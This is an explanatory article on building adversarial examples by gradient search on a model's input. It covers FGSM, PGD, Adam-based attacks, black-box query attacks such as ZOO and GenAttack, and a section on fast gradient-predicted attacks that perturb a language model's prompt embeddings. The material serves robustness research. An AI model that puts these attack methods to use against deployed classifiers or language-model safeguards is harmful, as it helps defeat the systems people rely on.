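# Adversarial examples by gradient descent on the input: how white-box search finds inputs with chosen outputs

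## Changing the input instead of the weights

An adversarial example is an input built to make a machine-learning model give an output that a person would call wrong. One example is a photograph that any person still recognizes as a dog but an image classifier labels "ostrich". The most direct way to build one requires access to the model's weights, the numbers set by training. The searcher keeps the weights fixed, chooses an output, and uses gradient descent to adjust the input in small steps until the model returns that output. The search can also start from random noise instead of a photograph, and it can end at an input that means nothing to a person even though it produces the chosen output.

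### A network as a function

A trained neural network is a function f that takes a list of numbers x and returns another list, the output vector f(x). The weights determine which output each input produces. For a 28-by-28-pixel grey-scale picture of a handwritten digit, x has 784 entries, each a brightness between 0 and 1.

The contents of the output vector depend on the model. An image classifier produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the label. Other models return an embedding, the vector they use internally to represent a token (a word or a piece of one), a text or an image. A language model returns a score for every token that could come next.

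Any number that depends on the output, such as the score for "7", has a gradient with respect to the input. This gradient is a list of derivatives, one per pixel, each giving the rate at which the score changes when that pixel alone changes slightly. A short move of all the pixels along the gradient raises the score faster than any other move of the same length, and a move against it lowers the score fastest. In a linear model, where the score is w·x + b, the gradient is w at every input. In a deep network, it differs from one input to the next, and software computes it with the chain rule.

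### The loop

Training uses gradients too, with the roles reversed. Engineers hold the examples fixed and move the weights. They measure with a loss, a single number, how far the outputs are from the ones they want, differentiate that number with respect to the weights, and shift the weights so that it falls. In an input search the weights stay and the input moves:

1. Choose a starting input. A photograph, a uniform grey field and random noise will all do.
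2. Choose a target output, which may be a label or a complete output vector.
3. Run the network on the current input and compute the loss, for instance the mean absolute error, the average size of the differences between output and target.
4. Differentiate the loss with respect to every coordinate of the input.
5. Move the input a short step in the direction that lowers the loss, and return to step 3 until the loss is small enough or stops falling.

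The loop stops when it reaches an input that satisfies the output constraint, a condition on the output alone, such as "within 0.01 of this vector". This input is called the found input. The set of all inputs whose outputs meet the constraint is the constraint's preimage. A successful search finds one member of the preimage, and which one it finds depends on the starting input, the step size and the loss function.

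Training has to find weights that work for many examples, whereas a search has to find one input that meets one condition. For a digit image, the search can adjust 784 numbers to do so. Training examples also come from the world, while the search constructs its own input. None of the five steps requires that input to resemble a natural one, meaning the kind the model was trained on and a person would recognise. A searcher who wants that resemblance has to add it as a requirement.

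### What the searcher knows and wants

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a vocabulary for this field, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Its 2025 edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues) defines an adversarial example as a test input that somebody has modified so that a deployed model misclassifies it or otherwise misbehaves. The search is targeted if the attacker chooses the class the model should return, and untargeted if any incorrect class will do. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field's first ten years, calls these "error-specific" and "error-generic" evasion. To make the search untargeted, the searcher only needs to change step 2 of the loop, naming the correct label as the one to move away from.

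Step 4 requires derivatives, so the attacker's access to the model matters more than the attacker's aim. Vassilev and colleagues generally define a "white-box" attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and classify an attacker who has the model and its parameters but not the data as "gray-box". For evasion attacks, however, they define a white-box attacker as one who knows the architecture and parameters. This second definition is more useful for gradient search, because the architecture and parameters are enough to compute exact gradients without the training data.

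Black-box access is the ability to send inputs and read outputs without seeing the weights. An attacker who can read scores can estimate the gradient from many queries, and one who sees only labels can still search along the boundary between classes. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to the same account. An attacker can also train a substitute model, run the white-box search on it, and send the resulting input to the target.

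NIST (2026) released a draft successor on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. It focuses on attacks on agentic systems, and NIST describes its terminology as consistent with the literature. The draft uses "SI systems" instead of "AI systems" because an executive order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

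### Three tasks with the same loss

The loop leaves open what the found input is for, and people run it for three quite different purposes: perturbation, synthesis and recovery.

Perturbation starts from a natural input x₀ and allows only a small change. The search lowers the loss subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max, where d is a measure of distance and d_max is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. A perturbation succeeds if the output changes but a person still sees what was there before. The budget only roughly enforces the second condition, because the distance between lists of pixels doesn't measure what people notice.

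Synthesis drops the perturbation budget, so any input whose output meets the constraint counts as a full success, even if that input is noise.

In a recovery task, someone has already run the model on an input x*, and the searcher has the output y = f(x*) and wants to find x* itself. The loss is again the distance between f(x) and y, so it is zero at x* and at every other input that produces y. A loss of zero is therefore enough for a synthesis task, but it does not show that the searcher has found x*. For that, the searcher also needs a reason to think that no other input produces y, or outside knowledge of what x* was like.

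Suppose Anna writes a "3" and a classifier returns ten probabilities for it, with 0.9 on "3". Perturbing means altering a few of her pixels until the label becomes "7". Synthesising means searching for any 784 brightness values that produce the original ten probabilities. Recovering means trying to reconstruct Anna's handwriting, so a search that returns static has failed, however closely its probabilities match.

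The word "modified" in the NIST definition fits perturbation best. A patch of noise that a classifier labels "3" need not be a modified version of anything, but it is an adversarial example in the broader sense of the opening paragraph, because a person would call the label wrong. A correctly recovered input is not adversarial in either sense, because the model's output for it has not changed. The closest term to recovery in the NIST glossary is data reconstruction, but that term covers sensitive records in a model's training data, not an input that someone gave to a trained model.

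### Two papers of 2013

People fooled other classifiers before they fooled deep networks. Vassilev and colleagues trace early instances of evasion to theoretical work from 1988 and to attacks in 2004 on the linear classifiers in spam filters. They credit two groups with independently discovering in 2013 that gradient optimisation can be used to fool a much wider range of models.

One group came from computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, posted online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues considered a detector that gives each file a score g(x), positive for malicious and negative for legitimate, and an attacker trying to get a malicious file x₀ past it. They lowered g(x) by gradient descent, and whenever a step went further than d_max from x₀, they projected the point back onto the edge of the permitted region. Their attacker lowers the score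 as far as the distance limit allows, rather than stopping just below zero, because a defender could catch a file that barely passes by shifting the threshold a little.

Biggio and colleagues mainly tested the attack on malware in PDF files, using 500 malicious and 500 harmless documents and a detector that counts keywords in the file's structure. An attacker can easily add objects to a PDF but can hardly remove any without breaking it, so the search could only raise the counts. With the detector set to flag 0.5% of harmless files by mistake, adding 5 to 10 keywords got almost every malicious file past a linear support vector machine. Because the gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, the search kept adding the keyword with the most useful weight until its count reached the cap, then moved on to the next. Attackers without the weights trained surrogate models on 100 files labelled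 by the real detector, attacked those instead, and did only slightly worse.

Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, but this reflected a weakness of the search at least as much as a strength of the networks. The network's score g is the output of a sigmoid, which levels off near 0 and 1, so every derivative of the score contains the factor g(1 − g), which almost vanishes at both ends. For most malicious files, the gradient was therefore too small to follow, and the search stopped after a few steps. Evasion rose when the experimenters added a second term to the loss that drew the search towards regions full of legitimate files.

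That second term is an early case of a prior, a term or restriction that favours inputs resembling natural ones. Its effect is easiest to see in Biggio and colleagues' demonstration with handwritten digits, where they altered a "3" so that a linear classifier would label it "7". They could change the image by a total of 5,000 grey levels across its 784 pixels, about 2.5% of the largest change possible. Without the prior, the classifier reliably returned "7" for an image that only weakly resembled one. With the prior, the score fell more slowly and the image came to look like a mixture of a "3" and a "7". Both images satisfied the condition on the output, but only the prior pushed the search towards the shape of a "7". Biggio and colleagues explained that a classifier's score doesn't measure how likely an input is to occur, so descent can reach regions with no data, where training has done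 little to constrain the score.

The other group worked on image recognition, and it gave adversarial examples their name. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, asked for the smallest change r that makes a classifier give a chosen label l to the image x + r, with every pixel still between 0 and 1. That problem is hard to solve exactly. They replaced it with one that a standard optimiser can handle, and minimised

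c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

where the loss falls as the network moves towards label l, and the constant c sets the price of changing the image. The optimiser was box-constrained L-BFGS, a relative of gradient descent that estimates curvature from recent gradients and keeps each coordinate within its limits. An outer search adjusts c, so as to arrive at an adversarial example of minimum distance, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains in a later restatement of the method.

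Szegedy and colleagues report that this worked on every network and every sample they tried. Their best-known pictures come from tests on AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time. AlexNet correctly classified a set of randomly chosen photographs but labelled a near-identical copy of each one "ostrich".

A comparison with random noise shows how much the gradient contributes. On handwritten digits, the searches had to change pixels by about 0.06 on average (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1) to reduce two small networks from perfect accuracy on their training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused the same networks no errors. Noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier was still right about half the time. Adversarial inputs are therefore very rare among the neighbours of an image, but a search that follows the gradient still finds them.

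Some of the inputs found this way also caused errors in other networks. The group trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the digit data, and examples built for one caused 5.9% errors on the other. When they enlarged the changes to size 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. An attacker who lacks the real model's weights can therefore build examples on a substitute model.

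To explain why such inputs exist, Szegedy and colleagues guessed that the inputs form pockets of very low probability close to virtually every test image, but said they had no deep understanding of how often these pockets occur. Linear classifiers have the same problem, although many readers took the result for a defect of deep networks in particular. In Szegedy and colleagues' own tables, the search also succeeded on classifiers with no hidden layers, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) made the point explicit a year later.

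## How an output error becomes a change to the input

Step 4 of the loop differentiates the loss with respect to every coordinate of the input. When the loss is a sum of squared differences, a short formula shows how much each output error contributes to the derivative for each pixel.

### The transposed Jacobian

Write y* for the target output and take the loss

L(x) = ½‖f(x) − y*‖² = ½ Σᵢ (fᵢ(x) − yᵢ*)²

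This is half the sum of the squared differences between outputs and targets, which equals the mean squared error up to a constant. The ½ cancels the 2 that comes down when one differentiates a square. If the input coordinate xⱼ changes slightly, output fᵢ changes at the rate ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ, so the chain rule gives

∂L/∂xⱼ = Σᵢ (fᵢ(x) − yᵢ*) · ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ

The derivatives ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ fill a table with one row for each output and one column for each input coordinate. This table is the Jacobian, J(x). The sum above runs down column j and multiplies each entry by the error of the output in that row. Doing this for every column at once amounts to multiplying the error vector by the transposed Jacobian, the same table with rows and columns exchanged:

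∇L(x) = J(x)ᵀ (f(x) − y*)

For a digit classifier the error f(x) − y* has ten entries and the gradient has 784. An output contributes to the gradient at a pixel only if that output is off target and that pixel affects it. The plain step subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the input, with a step size η:

x_new = x − η J(x)ᵀ (f(x) − y*)

### A calculation by hand

Take a model with three inputs and two outputs, f(x) = Wx, where W has the rows (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, −1). The first output is x₁ + 2x₂ and the second is x₂ − x₃. Because the model is linear, its Jacobian is W at every input. The search starts at (0, 0, 0), with the target (4, 1) and a step size of 0.1.

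The first output vector is (0, 0), so the error is (−4, −1). The gradient has three entries:

- for x₁: 1·(−4) + 0·(−1) = −4
- for x₂: 2·(−4) + 1·(−1) = −9
- for x₃: 0·(−4) + (−1)·(−1) = 1

Subtracting a tenth of (−4, −9, 1) from the start gives the new input (0.4, 0.9, −0.1), whose output is (2.2, 1.0). The loss has fallen from 8.5 to 1.62. Further steps repeat the same arithmetic:

| Step | Input | Output | Loss |
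|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 8.5 |
| 1 | (0.4, 0.9, −0.1) | (2.2, 1.0) | 1.62 |
| 2 | (0.58, 1.26, −0.1) | (3.1, 1.36) | 0.47 |
| 3 | (0.67, 1.404, −0.064) | (3.478, 1.468) | 0.25 |
| limit | (1, 1.5, 0.5) | (4, 1) | 0 |

The second output matches its target exactly after one step, then moves past it on the next. Both outputs depend on x₂, and the search keeps raising x₂ because the first output is still too low. Later steps correct the second output, mostly by changing x₃.

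Each step multiplies the error by the same matrix, I − 0.1·WWᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. WWᵀ has the rows (5, 2) and (2, 2), and its eigenvalues are 6 and 1. Each step multiplies the part of the error along the direction (2, 1) by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the part along (1, −2) by 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Both multipliers are between 0 and 1, so the search converges. The first part is almost gone after five steps, but the second shrinks so slowly that it takes 42 steps to bring both outputs within 0.01 of the target. With a step size above 1/3, the multiplier for the first part would drop below −1, and that part would grow at every step.

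Every step adds a combination of the rows of W, so a search that starts at zero can only reach inputs of the form a(1, 2, 0) + b(0, 1, −1). Such an input produces the output (5a + 2b, 2a + 2b), which equals (4, 1) only when a = 1 and b = −½. The search therefore ends at (1, 1.5, 0.5), although other inputs, such as (4, 0, −1), also produce (4, 1). A different loss would change the path. With mean absolute error, only the signs of the two errors would affect the gradient, and the first gradient would be (−0.5, −1.5, 0.5).

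### Networks with layers

In a deep network the Jacobian is a product of simpler matrices. Li, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical View of Linear Backpropagation and Its Convergence*, write it out for a network with two layers of weights, g(x) = Vσ(Wx). Here σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero. Let D be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each hidden unit that is switched on (its input is positive) and a 0 for each unit that is off. The Jacobian is then VDW, and the gradient is

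∇L(x) = Wᵀ D Vᵀ (g(x) − y*)

Evaluating this product from right to left is the backpropagation algorithm. Vᵀ spreads the output error over the hidden units, D removes the share of any unit that was off, and Wᵀ spreads what remains over the input coordinates. Each extra layer adds another pair of factors. The computer multiplies a vector by a matrix at every step, so it never needs to write out the full Jacobian, which would have about 150 million entries for a classifier with 1,000 classes and 224-by-224-pixel colour images.

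D depends on x, so the search has to compute a new gradient after every step. *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks* (Yu and Gao, 2024) describes the input space of a ReLU network as divided into regions, one for each pattern of units that are on or off. Within a region, the network is exactly linear apart from a constant, so its Jacobian doesn't change. But the number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the number of units, and in a deep network each region is typically small. Even a short step can cross into a region with a very different Jacobian, where the old gradient no longer predicts how the loss will change.

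### The signed step

The plain step moves each pixel in proportion to its derivative, so a few influential pixels may change a lot while most hardly move. In an attack on a photograph the limit is often on the change to any single pixel, and then it pays to use the full allowance everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed to keep only the sign of each derivative:

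x_new = x − ε · sign(∇L(x))

Every coordinate moves up or down by ε. This is the targeted form of the fast gradient sign method. The original, untargeted version adds the signed gradient of the loss for the correct label.

In the three-input example, the plain step above changed one coordinate by 0.9 and reached a loss of 1.62. A signed step that changes every coordinate by 0.9 goes to (0.9, 0.9, −0.9), where the output is (2.7, 1.8) and the loss is lower, at 1.165. But a second signed step of the same size overshoots to (1.8, 1.8, 0) and raises the loss to 1.3. Signed steps stay the same length until the searcher reduces ε, whereas plain steps shrink as the error shrinks.

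Goodfellow and colleagues built the method on an argument about why small changes work at all. Consider a linear score w·x with n input coordinates, and let the perturbation r change each coordinate by at most ε. The score changes by the sum of the products wⱼrⱼ. Each product is largest when rⱼ equals ε with the sign of wⱼ, and if the weights have an average size of m, the total change is then

ε · m · n

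The limit on each pixel's change doesn't depend on the number of pixels, n, but the total effect on the score grows with n. Many changes too small to see can therefore add up to a large change in the output.

Suppose a colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 coordinates, every weight has size 0.01, and ε is 0.007. The signed perturbation changes the score by about 10.5. Random noise of the same size, with each sign decided by a coin toss, typically changes it by about 0.027, because the contributions mostly cancel. The ratio is the square root of the number of coordinates, about 388. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' comparison of optimised changes with random noise.

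Goodfellow and colleagues found that one signed step made classifiers get most handwritten digits wrong. They set ε to 0.25, a large change that still leaves the digits readable because nearly all their pixels are black or white. A softmax classifier with no hidden layer got 99.9% of the digits wrong, and a deeper network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. They also tested a linear classifier that only had to tell a 3 from a 7, for which the signed step is provably the most damaging change within the limit. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The perturbation was the same pattern of signs for every image, and a person would not readily connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

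The arithmetic explains why the output is sensitive, but not why the new output is wrong. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) separates these two questions. It gives a formula for reversing the decision of a linear classifier that depends on the sign of w·x. Every coordinate moves by 2|w·x| divided by the sum of the absolute weights, in the direction that lowers |w·x|. This change can be tiny when there are many coordinates. But if the classifier's boundary matched the true boundary between the classes, the altered input really would belong to the other class. An adversarial example requires the classifier's boundary to pass closer to the input than the true one does. The linearity argument therefore also needs the fact that people judge images by something other than the classifier's score.

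*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) gives more direct evidence against the linearity argument for deep networks. Its method, ExactLine, finds every point at which a network passes from one linear piece to the next along a straight line between two inputs. An image and its signed-gradient counterpart lay on different pieces, whereas the linearity argument, taken literally, implies that they should lie on the same one. The network also changed pieces more often along the signed-gradient direction than along a random direction.

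This is evidence against the claim that linearity is the cause, but it is less of a problem for the method. The signed step needs the derivatives at the starting point to usefully predict the change across the whole step, and they can do so even if the network's slope changes many times along the way. The prediction gets worse with distance, which is the practical reason for taking several short steps instead of one long one.

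### Staying within the budget

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the repeated version standard under the name of projected gradient descent, or PGD. Each round takes a signed step of size α, smaller than the perturbation budget ε, and then returns the result to the permitted region:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t − α · sign(∇L(x_t)) )

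Π stands for projection, which replaces a point by the nearest permitted one. When the budget limits each pixel separately, projection is clipping, which moves any value outside the range from x₀ − ε to x₀ + ε to the nearest end of that range. A second clip keeps every value between 0 and 1 so that the result is a valid image. For a pixel that starts at 0.98, with a common budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), the two clips together allow values from 0.949 to 1.

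A budget can make the target output unreachable. If no coordinate in the three-input example may move more than 0.5 from zero, the first output, x₁ + 2x₂, cannot exceed 1.5. After clipping, the first plain step ends at (0.4, 0.5, −0.1). The search settles at (0.5, 0.5, −0.5), where the output is (1.5, 1) and the loss is 3.125, the lowest any permitted input can reach. A search can therefore stop at a positive loss even when it has found the best permitted input, so the searcher has to check whether any permitted input produces the target output.

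For deep networks, people usually can't check this by hand, and a single run might also miss a better result. Mądry and colleagues tested how much that matters by restarting the search from random points within the budget, 100,000 times for each of several test images. They were trying to raise the loss for the correct label, so a higher loss was better. The loss climbed quickly and levelled off, and the final values for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers. The end points were nearly as far apart as random points within the budget.

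From this they conjectured that no method relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, though they could not rule out rare inputs with a much higher loss that gradient methods fail to find. The experiment also tested untargeted search within a small budget, so it gives little reason to expect equally reliable results from a search that starts from noise and has to match a complete output vector. The conjecture has held up well within its own setting. Nine years later, in *MoCo-EA*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) still count PGD among the strongest attacks of this type, and they build their own attack from two PGD runs with different random starts.

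### What Adam adds

The rules above use only the current gradient. Optimisers such as Adam, which engineers mostly use for training, also use earlier ones. Adam keeps two running averages for each input coordinate, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Typical values are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. Both averages start at zero, which biases them toward zero, so at step t Adam first corrects them by dividing m by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v by 1 − β₂ᵗ. It then changes the coordinate by −α · m/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

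On the first step, m/√v is g divided by its own size, so Adam's first move is a signed step. After that, a coordinate moves by roughly α per step if its derivative keeps the same sign, and much less if the sign keeps changing, because m is then near zero. The first average, m, therefore damps the zigzag that signed steps produce near a solution, and the second, v, lets pixels with weak derivatives move about as far as pixels with strong ones.

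This helps when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others, as in the hand calculation, where one part of the error shrank by 60% a step and the other by 10%. The attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* used Adam to minimise the sum of a target loss and the squared distance from the original image. It kept the pixels in range by a change of variables instead of clipping. Each pixel was written as ½(tanh u + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any u, so the optimiser could change u freely. Adam minimises the same objective as the plain step and finds the same kind of input, often in fewer rounds.

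### What the weights save

All of these rules require a gradient, which white-box access lets us compute efficiently. A forward pass computes the output, and one backward pass through the layers then gives the derivative of the loss with respect to every input coordinate. The backward pass takes roughly as much computation as a few forward passes, however many pixels the image has.

Someone with black-box access can estimate the same derivatives using one-sided finite differences. They change one coordinate by a small amount h, run the model again, and divide the change in loss by h. This requires one run for the unaltered image and one for each coordinate, which is 150,529 forward passes per gradient for a 224 × 224 colour image. A ten-step search would need about 1.5 million forward passes, compared with ten forward and ten backward passes for someone who has the weights.

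An early black-box attack, ZOO, worked this way, except that it nudged each coordinate both up and down. Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018) calculate in *GenAttack* that one full gradient for a 299 × 299 colour image would take 536,406 queries. ZOO needed fewer queries per update because it changed only a few coordinates at a time, but each update then achieved little.

An attacker can also search without any gradient, even an estimated one. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes this method as random search, which proposes a change and keeps it if the scores improve. GenAttack, a search of this kind, keeps six altered copies of the image and rates each by how strongly the model favours the target class. It then breeds new copies by taking each pixel from one of two parents, adds random noise, clips them to the budget, and carries the best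 copy over unchanged. On ImageNet photographs, it computes the noise on a coarser grid and enlarges it, so that neighbouring pixels change together.

More recent attacks make better use of each query. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, train a very small network during the attack to predict how well a proposed perturbation will work. They use this predictor to improve the next proposal, with 120 updates for every query to the real model, so their own computation replaces some queries. They compare their attack, RIBA, with Square Attack, which adds coloured squares at random.

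An attack is hardest when the model returns only a label. A score shows whether a change helped a little, but a label stays the same until the input crosses a decision boundary. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that attacks need dozens of queries when the model returns scores and thousands when it returns only labels. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) tests the label-only case with a targeted attack on ImageNet that randomly flips the signs of parts of a perturbation.

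| Search | Attacker sees | Goal | Images | Queries | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | scores | chosen class | CIFAR-10 | 2,064,798 (median) | Alzantot and colleagues |
| GenAttack | scores | chosen class | CIFAR-10 | 804 (median) | Alzantot and colleagues |
| GenAttack | scores | chosen class | ImageNet | 11,081 (median) | Alzantot and colleagues |
| Square Attack | scores | any wrong class | CIFAR-10 | 67 (median) | Krone and colleagues |
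| RIBA | scores | any wrong class | CIFAR-10 | 50 (median) | Krone and colleagues |
| Sign Flip Attack | label only | chosen class | ImageNet | 10,522 (mean) | *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* |

CIFAR-10 images have only 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 coordinates, and ImageNet images are far larger. Reaching any wrong class is also much easier than reaching a chosen one, and the models and budgets differ, so the drop from 804 queries to 50 doesn't measure eight years' progress. The medians for ZOO, GenAttack, Square Attack and RIBA leave out failed attacks, which makes a method that often fails look better than it is. On ImageNet, for example, ZOO reached the chosen class for only 18% of the images.

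Still, 50 queries is less than 2% of the 3,073 that one finite-difference gradient would take on an image of that size. The linearity argument may explain how so few queries can work. If all the weights have the same size and a perturbation has the right sign on a fraction p of the coordinates, it has 2p − 1 of the full effect, or a tenth of it when 55% of the signs are right. In the earlier illustration, that changes the score by about 1, compared with 0.027 for noise.

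A good starting point can also save queries. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* reports that starting the sign-flipping attack from a perturbation built on another model cut the average number of queries from 10,522 to 2,350, and half of the images needed no more than 12. Much of that saving comes from gradients computed on the other model, whose weights the attacker has.

These attacks only need the intended label to score highest. Matching a complete output vector to within 0.01 is a stricter task, and none of these query counts are for that task. Near such a target, most random changes make the match worse, so the exact gradient should help more there.

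### Approximate and predicted gradients

An attacker who can compute the exact gradient may still do well to use an altered one. Li and colleagues studied a version of backpropagation that leaves out the matrix D, so hidden units that were off still pass the error back and the result is no longer the gradient of the loss. Their theoretical model is a two-layer network with random weights, and the target is the network's output for some input x*. In this model, the altered gradient points on average along the line between x and x*, while the true gradient has an extra term that turns it away from that line. They prove that after any number of small enough steps, the search using the altered gradient is on average at least as close to x* as the search using the true gradient. For trained weights, which the proof doesn't cover, they report that experiments with image classifiers agree with it.

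Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, drop the backward pass altogether. They worked with language models and perturbed the embeddings of the prompt's tokens. While a language model processes a prompt, it computes a hidden state h at every layer, and their method guesses the gradient from one of these by a linear formula:

∇S ≈ A·h + b

S is the score to be raised. A and b are found by computing exact gradients for a set of training prompts and fitting the formula to them by regression. After that, an attack needs only part of a forward pass, one multiplication by A, and a signed step.

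On Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, this raised the number of attempts per second from 5.1 to 60.5. The share that succeeded fell from 12.6% to 6.8%, but successes per second still rose from 0.65 to 4.11, a gain of 532%. The extra speed is useful to someone who needs many adversarial examples, for instance to train a more robust model, and doesn't mind which attempts fail.

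Predicted gradients fall much further behind exact ones in a long search on one input. With ten steps, exact gradients succeeded on 35.6% of the prompts and predicted gradients on only 3.9%, a lower rate than with a single predicted step. Ciosek and colleagues suspect that the errors compound from step to step. The quality of the prediction also varied in ways that are hard to explain. On a second set of prompts and a different model, success with the signed step dropped from 22% to 4%, while success with an unsigned step rose from 8% to 22%.

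The reported speeds also exclude the time needed to fit the predictor. In one setting, fitting took between 159 and 260 seconds, and it took 1,280 to 2,113 one-step attacks to save that much time. The fit holds for only one model, one objective and one kind of prompt, and it requires exact gradients, so it can't replace white-box access. A search for a single input rarely takes more than a few hundred steps, which is too few for the predictor to save time over backpropagation.

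## Choosing the loss: mean absolute error and its alternatives

The loss affects the search only through its derivatives with respect to the outputs. Call this list of derivatives g, with gᵢ = ∂L/∂fᵢ. For any loss, the chain rule gives the input gradient as

∇L(x) = J(x)ᵀ g

For half the sum of squared errors, g is the error vector f(x) − y*, as in the hand calculation. Changing the loss changes g but not the Jacobian, so we can learn a good deal about a loss from g alone, without knowing anything about the network.

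### Six losses and their derivatives

The error of output i is eᵢ = fᵢ(x) − yᵢ*, and n is the number of outputs. For classifiers, z denotes the logits, p the softmax probabilities, q the target probabilities and t the target class.

| Loss | Formula | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (MAE) | (1/n) Σ ∣eᵢ∣ | sign(eᵢ)/n for output i |
| Mean squared error (MSE) | (1/n) Σ eᵢ² | 2eᵢ/n for output i |
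| Cross-entropy | −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ | pᵢ − qᵢ for logit i |
| KL divergence | Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) | pᵢ − qᵢ for logit i |
| Cosine distance | 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between f and y* | (u cos θ − v)/‖f‖, where u and v are f and y* scaled to length 1 |
| Logit margin | (largest zᵢ with i ≠ t) − z_t | 1 for the leading rival, −1 for the target, 0 for the rest |

MAE and MSE compare two vectors entry by entry, so they work for any kind of output. Summing the errors instead of averaging them only multiplies the gradient by n, the number of entries, so dividing the step size by n gives the same update.

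Cross-entropy and KL divergence both compare two probability distributions, and they differ only by the entropy of the target, −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ. This term doesn't depend on the input, so their gradients are identical. KL divergence is easier to use as a stopping rule because it is zero at a perfect match. The order of the two distributions matters. *Input Optimization*, a blog post about turning one handwritten digit into another by this kind of search, swaps the prediction and the target in its cross-entropy formula. For a one-hot target, which is 1 for the target class and 0 for every other class, the swapped formula contains the logarithm of zero.

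Cosine distance depends only on direction. The output (8, 2) is at distance zero from the target (4, 1), even though both entries are twice as large. Ignoring length is acceptable for embeddings that people compare by direction, and researchers have tried cosine distance alongside L1 and L2 losses when searching for prompts to the language model GPT-2. It would not work at the start of the three-input example, because the output there is (0, 0), which has no direction.

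The logit margin is negative when the target class has the highest logit, so it closely matches the goal of a targeted attack on a label. It doesn't set values for the other outputs, so it can't be used to match a complete output vector. A loss can also set a target value for a single logit. For example, one search for generated images uses |200 − z_t|.

### Mean absolute error on the three-input example

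The derivative of the absolute value is 1 or −1 for any nonzero error. An output that is off by 4 therefore contributes no more to the input's gradient than it would if it were off by 0.001. The derivative doesn't exist when the error is exactly zero, and software normally uses 0 there.

Take the linear model from before, with f(x) = (x₁ + 2x₂, x₂ − x₃), the target (4, 1) and the start (0, 0, 0). Both outputs are too low at first, so the gradient of the MAE is (−0.5, −1.5, 0.5). With a step size of 0.4, the first step goes to (0.2, 0.6, −0.2), and the search continues like this:

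| Step | Output | Signs of the errors | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | −, − | 2.5 |
| 1 | (1.4, 0.8) | −, − | 1.4 |
| 2 | (2.8, 1.6) | −, + | 0.9 |
| 3 | (3.4, 1.6) | −, + | 0.6 |
| 4 | (4.0, 1.6) | 0, + | 0.3 |
| 5 | (3.6, 1.2) | −, + | 0.3 |
| 6 | (4.2, 1.2) | +, + | 0.2 |
| 7 | (2.8, 0.4) | −, − | 0.9 |
| 8 | (4.2, 1.2) | +, + | 0.2 |

From step 6 on, the outputs alternate between (4.2, 1.2) and (2.8, 0.4). At (4.2, 1.2) both outputs are only 0.2 too high, but the next step lowers them by 1.4 and 0.8, the same amounts by which the first step raised them. In steps 3 and 4, the first output's error would raise x₂ and the second's would lower it. These effects cancel, so the second output stays at 1.6 even though it is too high.

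A smaller constant step makes the cycle smaller, but the search takes longer to reach the target. With a step size of 0.005, it takes about 400 steps to bring both outputs within 0.01 of the target. The usual remedy is to start with large steps and shrink them. If each step is 10% smaller than the one before, starting from 0.4, both outputs are within 0.01 after 21 steps. The loop has to stop there, because the next step would move the first output away from the target again. If the steps shrink too fast, the outputs never reach the target. Halving the step every time, for example, leaves them near (2.4, 1.2).

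With MSE, the steps shrink by themselves because the derivative is proportional to the error. MSE needed 42 steps at the earlier step size of 0.1, and would need 18 at the best constant step size, 2/7. So the example shows that MAE needs a schedule and MSE doesn't, but not that either loss is faster. Both searches approach the same input, (1, 1.5, 0.5), because any loss on this model's outputs moves the input along combinations of the rows of W.

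When no input produces the target exactly, MSE and MAE can be lowest at different inputs. Suppose a model has one input x and three outputs, all equal to x, and the target is (0, 0, 9). MSE is lowest at x = 3, the mean of the three targets, where every output is wrong. MAE is lowest at x = 0, the median, where two outputs are exactly right and one is off by 9. Squaring gives large errors most of the influence, so minimizing MSE can reduce one large error while adding many small ones. The Huber loss is a compromise that is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so its gradient steps shrink near the target and the influence of any single error is limited.

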